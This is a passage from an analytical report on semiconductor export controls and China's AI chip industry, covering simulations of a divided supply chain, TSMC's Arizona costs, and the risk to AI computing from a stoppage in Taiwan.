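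Bonnet and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tracked monthly exports of 32 kinds of chip, wafer and chipmaking equipment from seven economies between January 2017 and August 2024. They compared restricted products going to China with the same products going elsewhere and with unrestricted products going to China. American chip exports to China fell by about 21 percent. American equipment exports to China showed no clear change, but equipment exports from the other economies to China rose by 66 percent on average, or about $11.5 billion a year.

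| Exporter | Change in equipment exports to China |
|---|---|
| European Union | +139% |
| Singapore | +94% |
| Japan | +65% |
| Taiwan | −38% |

The average rise falls to about 37 percent when Bonnet and colleagues control for changes in each country's demand for broad groups of products. Some of the rise was stockpiling by Chinese factories, which expected the Netherlands and Japan to introduce their own controls, as both did in 2023. Even so, China bought more foreign chipmaking equipment while buying fewer foreign chips, so the two national supply chains were becoming more connected in equipment as they separated in chips. The extra sales also gave European and Japanese toolmakers more money for research.

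### How good Chinese AI chips are

*China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend 910C runs language models at an estimated 60 to 70 percent of the speed of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. It also reports that the 910C is only about one-seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300 on 4-bit numbers. If chips improve 1.6-fold a year, the trend Epoch AI found, that sevenfold gap equals about four years of progress.

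Some of that gap comes from the number format. The B300 is unusually fast at 4 bits, and the only Chinese AI chip that supports FP8, a compressed 8-bit floating-point format, is Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. A buyer whose work needs 16-bit numbers would see a smaller gap.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, acknowledged in autumn 2026 that the company's chips are individually weaker than Nvidia's, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Huawei compensates by connecting many chips so that they work as one large computer. This makes manufacturing more important, because replacing one Nvidia B300 on 4-bit work would take at least seven Huawei 910Cs, and China's factories have trouble making enough of them.

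The Chinese foundry SMIC makes the 950PR on N+3, a 7 nm-class process that does not use EUV light. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on the same process. SMIC had fitted more transistors into a given area than before, but the chip was still clearly less efficient than foreign ones. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's 7 nm processes also yield substantially fewer working chips per wafer than TSMC's, and that Huawei aims to produce roughly 750,000 950PRs in 2026, fewer than customers want.

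### Who sells AI chips in China

Chinese companies have taken over much of their home market even so. The investment bank Bernstein estimated the following shares by value, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* and ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*:

| Year | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
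| 2024 | 66% | About 22% |
| 2025 | 40% | 40% |
| 2026, forecast without H200 sales | 8% | 55–60% |
| 2026, forecast with H200 sales | 30–35% | 45–48% |

The outcome for 2026 looks closer to the first forecast. If the market grew by 50 percent, as analysts expected on average, it would be worth about $31 billion. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Hopper sales in the quarter to October would then be about 8 percent of the year's total. Nvidia had officially shipped no new accelerators to China in the first half. TrendForce expected Chinese designs to take nearly 90 percent of high-end sales, up from its December 2025 forecast of about 50 percent.

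Nvidia shipped 2.2 million chips to China in 2025 and Huawei shipped 812,000, according to figures that Tom's Hardware quotes from the Chinese news site Guancha. Bernstein estimates that each company had about $8.2 billion in sales, which would imply an average price of $3,700 for an Nvidia chip and $10,000 for a Huawei one. This is hard to believe if both counts cover data-centre accelerators, so the Nvidia figure probably includes many cheaper cards.

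Share of sales is also weak evidence of how the chips are used. Chinese designs had over half the market by July 2026, but Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). Chinese sales figures also don't include chips rented in Malaysia or Singapore for training.

### Many designers and one foundry

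National separation has largely replaced one market leader with another inside China, rather than producing a competitive market. Huawei's forecast share alone would add between 3,025 and 3,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, far above the American threshold for high concentration.

Manufacturing is even more concentrated. Fifteen Chinese designers were competing for SMIC's 7 nm capacity in July 2026 (Liang and Li, 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). No other Chinese foundry was mass-producing chips of this class. SMIC told customers in August that wafer prices would rise, and Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* notes that they have no other foundry to turn to. TSMC was also raising prices, but its largest customers can at least approach Samsung and Intel.

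Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, may become a second supplier alongside SMIC. It owns the Shanghai factory where SiCarrier is working, and planned to produce a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. At that volume it would have far less experience than SMIC, so its early costs would be high.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Controls can increase research in China without speeding up AI hardware progress worldwide. A Chinese firm that develops its own version of a restricted part may earn a patent and become less dependent on imports, but buyers elsewhere already have the part. The Ascend 910C is a considerable achievement for a company without access to TSMC, yet it doesn't match a chip Nvidia released in 2022.

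Whether the controls have helped or slowed China's own chips is harder to determine, because we can't observe how Huawei would have done with continued access to TSMC. The controls gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have struggled to win. Its revenue from AI chips was on course to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, which pays for a lot of design work. But the controls also left it with worse factories. As long as SMIC is the bottleneck, additional demand mostly raises prices, and the price of the 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20 percent. The firms that Liu and colleagues studied after 2007 lost some of their inputs, whereas Huawei lost the use of a leading-edge foundry, which no domestic supplier could replace within a few years. A 49 percent rise in research spending is therefore weak evidence of how soon Huawei's chips will catch up.

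The response to the controls is clearer in software. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the early controls, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). DeepSeek worked with Huawei's engineers on V4, its April 2026 model, and gave Nvidia and AMD no early access to it. The split between countries is therefore also deepening the split between incompatible chip designs. But DeepSeek publishes its models, so developers everywhere can use any method it finds for getting more out of scarce hardware.

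China would advance the world's hardware frontier if it found a different route to better chips. Huawei says that a technique it calls LogicFolding could give it transistor densities comparable to a 1.4 nm process by 2031 without EUV machines. A separate supply chain makes such attempts more likely, since companies that can buy EUV machines from ASML have little reason to try them. This density is still only a target, and Huawei doesn't plan to export AI chips on a large scale because it can't meet demand at home.

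## Simulations of a divided supply chain

Export controls have only partly separated the American and Chinese chip industries, so estimating the effect of a complete split requires simulation. The main simulations are much simpler than the models of Intel and AMD. They apply an assumed change to recent sales and costs instead of using data to estimate how firms would respond, so their results follow directly from the assumptions.

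### Lost sales and lost research

Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, estimated how much American chip companies would cut research if they lost all their sales in China. Long works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. The calculation starts from a world chip market of $630.5 billion in 2024, of which China bought 24 percent. American companies supplied 50.7 percent of what China bought and spent 17.7 percent of their revenue on research:

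lost sales = $630.5 billion × 24% × 50.7% = $76.7 billion

lost research = $76.7 billion × 17.7% = $13.6 billion

American chip companies spent $56.2 billion on research that year, so the loss is about 24 percent. In milder scenarios, they lose 50, 25 or 10 percent of their Chinese sales, and research spending falls by about $7 billion, $3 billion or $1 billion, respectively.

The 24 percent is simply China's share of American chip companies' revenue ($76.7 billion out of $318 billion). The 17.7 percent doesn't affect it, because it applies equally to the sales that are lost and the sales that remain. The result depends on the assumption that research falls in exact proportion to revenue, and changing that assumption changes the answer a great deal:

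| Fall in research for each 1% fall in revenue | Cut in research |
|---|---|
| 0% | None |
| 0.5% | 12%, or $7 billion |
| 1% (ITIF's assumption) | 24%, or $14 billion |
| 1.5% | 36%, or $20 billion |

Long considers the assumption cautious, because companies with falling revenue usually spend a smaller share of it on research. An earlier Boston Consulting Group estimate that Long cites was proportionally larger, at 30 percent. A large cut is also plausible in theory, because research is worth less to a company with fewer customers. In Goettler and Gordon's formula for Intel's research, a company spending $1 billion a quarter would cut that by about 26 percent if each success became worth 24 percent less.

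The evidence from actual controls is less alarming. CSIS found that chip companies affected by Huawei's addition to the US Entity List in 2019 raised their research spending as much as other chip companies did. However, they lost only one customer, while ITIF simulates losing a whole country's market.

The 2024 figures are also out of date, which is a larger problem for AI chips. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was $115.8 billion, more than American chip companies' combined sales to China in all of 2024. If Nvidia had kept its 2024 share of China's AI chip market, it would be selling about $20 billion a year there. That is about 4 percent of its revenue at the current rate, so ITIF's method would imply a cut of about 4 percent in Nvidia's research. The Chinese market might be larger if Nvidia could sell its best chips there, but probably not six times as large.

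The simulation divides the lost sales among other countries in proportion to their existing market shares, which come from *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), a report by the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American trade body, and Boston Consulting Group (BCG). In the simulation, Chinese companies get only $9 billion of the $77 billion, less than South Korean, European, Taiwanese or Japanese companies. In AI chips, however, Chinese designers have taken most of Nvidia's former sales in China.

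A 24 percent cut in research spending would slow progress by less than 24 percent, because each extra dollar of research achieves less than the one before. Goettler and Gordon's estimates for Intel imply that the cut would lower the chance of an improvement in a given quarter from 50 to 43 percent if Intel had been spending $1 billion, and from 67 to 60 percent if it had been spending $2 billion, making progress 10 to 14 percent slower. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* also projects that five years after a full split, American companies would spend $57 billion a year on research, close to the 2024 level, instead of $72 billion.

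ITIF recommends keeping export controls to a minimum, which would benefit many of its donors. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm, Texas Instruments, TSMC and SIA among those that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. The list also includes large buyers of AI chips, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. ITIF publishes its method, so anyone can check the arithmetic, but presenting a complete split as the main case makes the controls look more costly than the milder versions do.

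### What self-sufficient regions would cost

SIA and BCG's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021) models a more extreme division, in which the United States, China, Europe and the rest of Asia each make every chip they use, with their own design software, machines and materials. The estimate covers the chips each region used in 2019. The lower figures assume one local company at each step, and the higher ones assume three.

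| Step | Upfront investment | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Design software and licensed circuit designs | $10–30 billion | $3–10 billion |
| Chip design | $30–95 billion | $10–35 billion |
| Manufacturing equipment | $90–275 billion | $20–60 billion |
| Materials | $15–40 billion | $5–10 billion |
| Manufacturing and packaging | $755–785 billion | $7–10 billion |
| Total | $900–1,225 billion | $45–125 billion |

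If chipmakers passed on all these costs, average chip prices would rise by 35 to 65 percent. The yearly costs alone equal about 11 to 30 percent of 2019 chip sales, which were roughly $420 billion, so more than half of the price rise must come from recovering the upfront investment.

Factories account for most of the investment but little of the yearly cost, which is mainly research. This is because each region would pay its own engineers to develop chips, software and machines that other regions already have. Having three companies at each step instead of one roughly triples the research cost. Some of this duplicated spending would buy extra chances of success, a benefit the estimate excludes.

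The estimate also assumes that companies keep their present efficiency after losing their worldwide scale. It leaves out the rise in unit costs when split production gives companies less experience, and the cost of failed attempts to develop products. SIA and BCG expected isolated industries to innovate less, but they didn't estimate by how much. The true cost of full self-sufficiency could therefore be well above their range. But no region has tried to make everything itself, and SIA and BCG called the idea more theoretical than attainable.

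SIA's members had reasons to want a high estimate of the cost of self-sufficiency, which is an argument against trade barriers that would shut American companies out of foreign markets. They also had reasons to want some new American factories. The report recommended $20 billion to $50 billion in federal incentives for them, and the industry's summary, SIA and BCG's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), used the findings to call for such incentives.

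### What TSMC's Arizona factories cost

TSMC began mass production of 4 nm chips in Arizona in late 2024. In July 2026 it raised its planned investment there to $265 billion, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). SIA and BCG had estimated that complete American self-sufficiency would cost $350 billion to $420 billion, so TSMC alone now plans to spend well over half that amount. The investment won't make the United States self-sufficient, because demand has grown and the Arizona factories still depend on suppliers in Asia.

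Estimates of the extra cost of making a wafer in Arizona range from under 10 percent to over 100 percent. Both figures come from the research firm TechInsights. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®*, explains that the low one compares hypothetical factories of the same size, built at the same time with the same equipment, while the high one compares TSMC's actual factories. *Producing wafers at TSMC Arizona is only 10% more expensive*, from Tom's Hardware, notes that Arizona was TSMC's first new overseas site in decades and had an inexperienced workforce. The low figure is therefore a better guide to the lasting effect of location, and the high one to the cost of starting production somewhere new.

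TSMC's accounts fit the high figure for now. The company expects its new overseas factories to lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 points later. The margin was 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, so production costs took 32.3 percent of revenue. If the overseas factories account for 2.5 points of that, they raised TSMC's average costs by about 8 percent. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) reports that over 90 percent of TSMC's capacity is in Taiwan. If factories abroad do 8 percent of the work, chips made there must cost roughly twice as much to produce as those made in Taiwan. This is only a rough check, since the figures include the cost of starting up factories that aren't yet at full production.

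The effect on buyers of accelerators is small. Production costs are about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue. If all of them rose by 8 percent and Nvidia passed the increase on dollar for dollar, its prices would rise by about 2 percent. At the recent rate of improvement in computation per dollar, that would be a one-time delay of less than three weeks. TSMC expects the introduction of its 2 nm process to lower its margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026, more than the overseas factories do at first.

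The head of TSMC Arizona said in October 2024 that the factory's early yield was about four percentage points higher than that of comparable factories in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues point out that this comparison favoured Arizona. TSMC had already been making 4 nm chips in Taiwan for over two years, so it could transfer a mature process. Arizona's first chips were also mostly small, about 100 square millimetres, while Taiwan was making Nvidia GPUs of nearly 800 square millimetres. If there are on average 0.1 defects per square centimetre and any defect ruins a chip, about 90 percent of the small chips work but only 45 percent of the large ones.

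Arizona has still done better than TSMC's previous attempt to manufacture in the United States. WaferTech, its factory in Washington state, took four years to run normally, and even then its profit margin was 20 to 25 percent lower than that of factories in Taiwan making the same products. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, expected a repeat and called American chip manufacturing "a very expensive exercise in futility". But TrendForce reported that the Arizona factory earned TSMC about NT$14.6 billion, or roughly $460 million, in the second quarter of 2026. Its profits can fluctuate sharply, and in one quarter of 2025 they fell from $140 million to $1.4 million after an outage at a gas supplier ruined wafers.

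TSMC's other subsidised factories provide less evidence about AI hardware. Its first Japanese factory began high-volume production in 2025, and the shell of its German factory was under construction that December. Both are for older processes, around 28 and 16 nm, and mainly serve makers of image sensors, cars and industrial equipment. TSMC plans to make 3 nm chips at a second factory in Japan.

All these factories spread production across countries without dividing it among more companies. TSMC can send its own engineers and a finished process to Arizona, but a new American competitor would have neither. The extra cost of Arizona therefore probably understates what a separate national supply chain would cost. China's experience is a better guide, and its chips are several years behind the most advanced ones.

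### If Taiwan's factories stopped

Concentration has a different drawback, which is that an earthquake, a blockade or a war in Taiwan could stop most leading-edge logic production at once. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of that production at 92 percent. The figure may be old, since SIA and BCG gave the same share for 2019, but Patel and colleagues also put it above 90 percent in December 2025. TSMC had nearly 20 factories and packaging plants under development in October 2026, 13 of them in Taiwan, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). New factories abroad will therefore reduce Taiwan's share only slowly.

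SIA and BCG estimated in 2021 that a complete one-year stoppage would cost Taiwanese foundries $42 billion in revenue and makers of electronic devices $490 billion. They reached the second figure by estimating what share of computers, phones, cars and other products relied on chips from Taiwan. If the loss were permanent, replacing the factories would take at least three years and $350 billion.

These figures are now much too low. TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion. At that rate, and with the same ratio of device makers' losses to foundries' losses, a one-year stoppage would cost device makers about $2.2 trillion. But that ratio comes from a market dominated by phones and PCs, and may not hold for AI chips.

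A year without new chips would leave the world with about 40 percent of the AI computing it would otherwise have had, because at the recent growth rate about 60 percent of capacity is less than a year old. Chips already in data centres would keep working, and their owners could charge more for them. The actual shortfall would be somewhat smaller, because stocks of finished chips would last for a while and factories in Arizona, South Korea and China might keep producing.

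Those factories could replace only a small part of Taiwan's output. Arizona's second factory is due to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and by then its 3 nm process will be a generation behind Taiwan's. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says it takes more than five years to develop a new process and chip, prepare the capacity and reach high volume. Copying an existing process would be faster, but 87 percent of TSMC's employees work in Taiwan, and their experience would be hard to replace.

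### Small inputs that can stop production

A stoppage does so much more damage than a price rise because of how costs add up. Akimitsu expresses this with an input's cost share, the fraction of a product's cost that goes on that input:

percentage rise in product cost ≈ cost share × percentage rise in input price

Gallium, a metal used in some chips, is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a large rise in its price would hardly matter, but losing the supply would stop production of chips that can't work without it. China makes about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

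SIA and BCG describe a similar risk with C4F6, a gas used to etch memory chips. World sales were only about $250 million in 2019. If one of the three main producing countries stopped supplying the gas, the loss of $60 million to $100 million of it could cost makers of flash memory $10 billion to $18 billion in sales. In a smaller interruption in 1993, an explosion at a Japanese factory cut off supplies of a resin used in chip packaging, and some memory prices rose from $30 to about $80 a megabyte.

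Akimitsu's formula is accurate only for modest price changes, because an input's cost share rises with its price. A supplier that controls an essential input could in principle raise its price a thousandfold. An input that had cost $1 in a $6,400 accelerator would then cost $1,000, a significant part of the total. Some concentrated inputs already have larger cost shares. High-bandwidth memory, for example, costs enough that its recent price rises have hurt buyers, even though supply never stopped.

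### A steady slowdown or a rare stoppage

Dividing production can slow progress every year, while concentrating it in one place risks a rare but long interruption. A simple comparison, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates, shows how large that risk must be to justify the slowdown.

Suppose that dividing production slows progress by 5 percent, so each calendar year brings only 0.95 years of the usual improvement. Suppose also that a stoppage in Taiwan would cost three years of progress, and that dividing production would avoid half of that loss. Dividing it then speeds up progress on average if:

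yearly chance of a stoppage × 3 × 0.5 > 0.05

The chance has to be above 3.3 percent a year. Other assumptions give very different thresholds:

| Yearly slowdown from dividing production | 3-year loss, fully avoided | 3-year loss, half avoided | 1-year loss, half avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 3.3% | 10% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 20% |

Nobody can estimate the yearly chance of a stoppage with much confidence, because the events that would cause a long one are too rare. Three years without production might also set progress back by less than three years, since engineers elsewhere could keep designing chips while factories stood idle. But the comparison treats a certain loss of 18 days a year as equal to a 1-in-60 chance of losing three years, and many people would accept a somewhat slower average pace to avoid that risk.

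The calculation changes if dividing production has a one-time cost, as with the higher prices from TSMC's overseas factories. Suppose those factories delay progress by 19 days but would prevent a tenth of the three years of progress lost in a stoppage. If the chance of a stoppage is 2 percent a year, they save an average of about two days a year and make up for the delay after about nine years. If they could prevent half the loss with the same delay, they would make up for it in less than two years.

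The protection depends on where the factories are and who can buy from them. A second foundry in Taiwan would add competition, but the same earthquake or blockade could stop both it and TSMC. Chinese factories might keep running, but they would be little help to Nvidia or Google if trade restrictions prevented those companies from ordering there. Samsung's factories in South Korea and Intel's in the United States offer more protection if they have spare capacity and accelerator designers have already adapted some chips to their processes.
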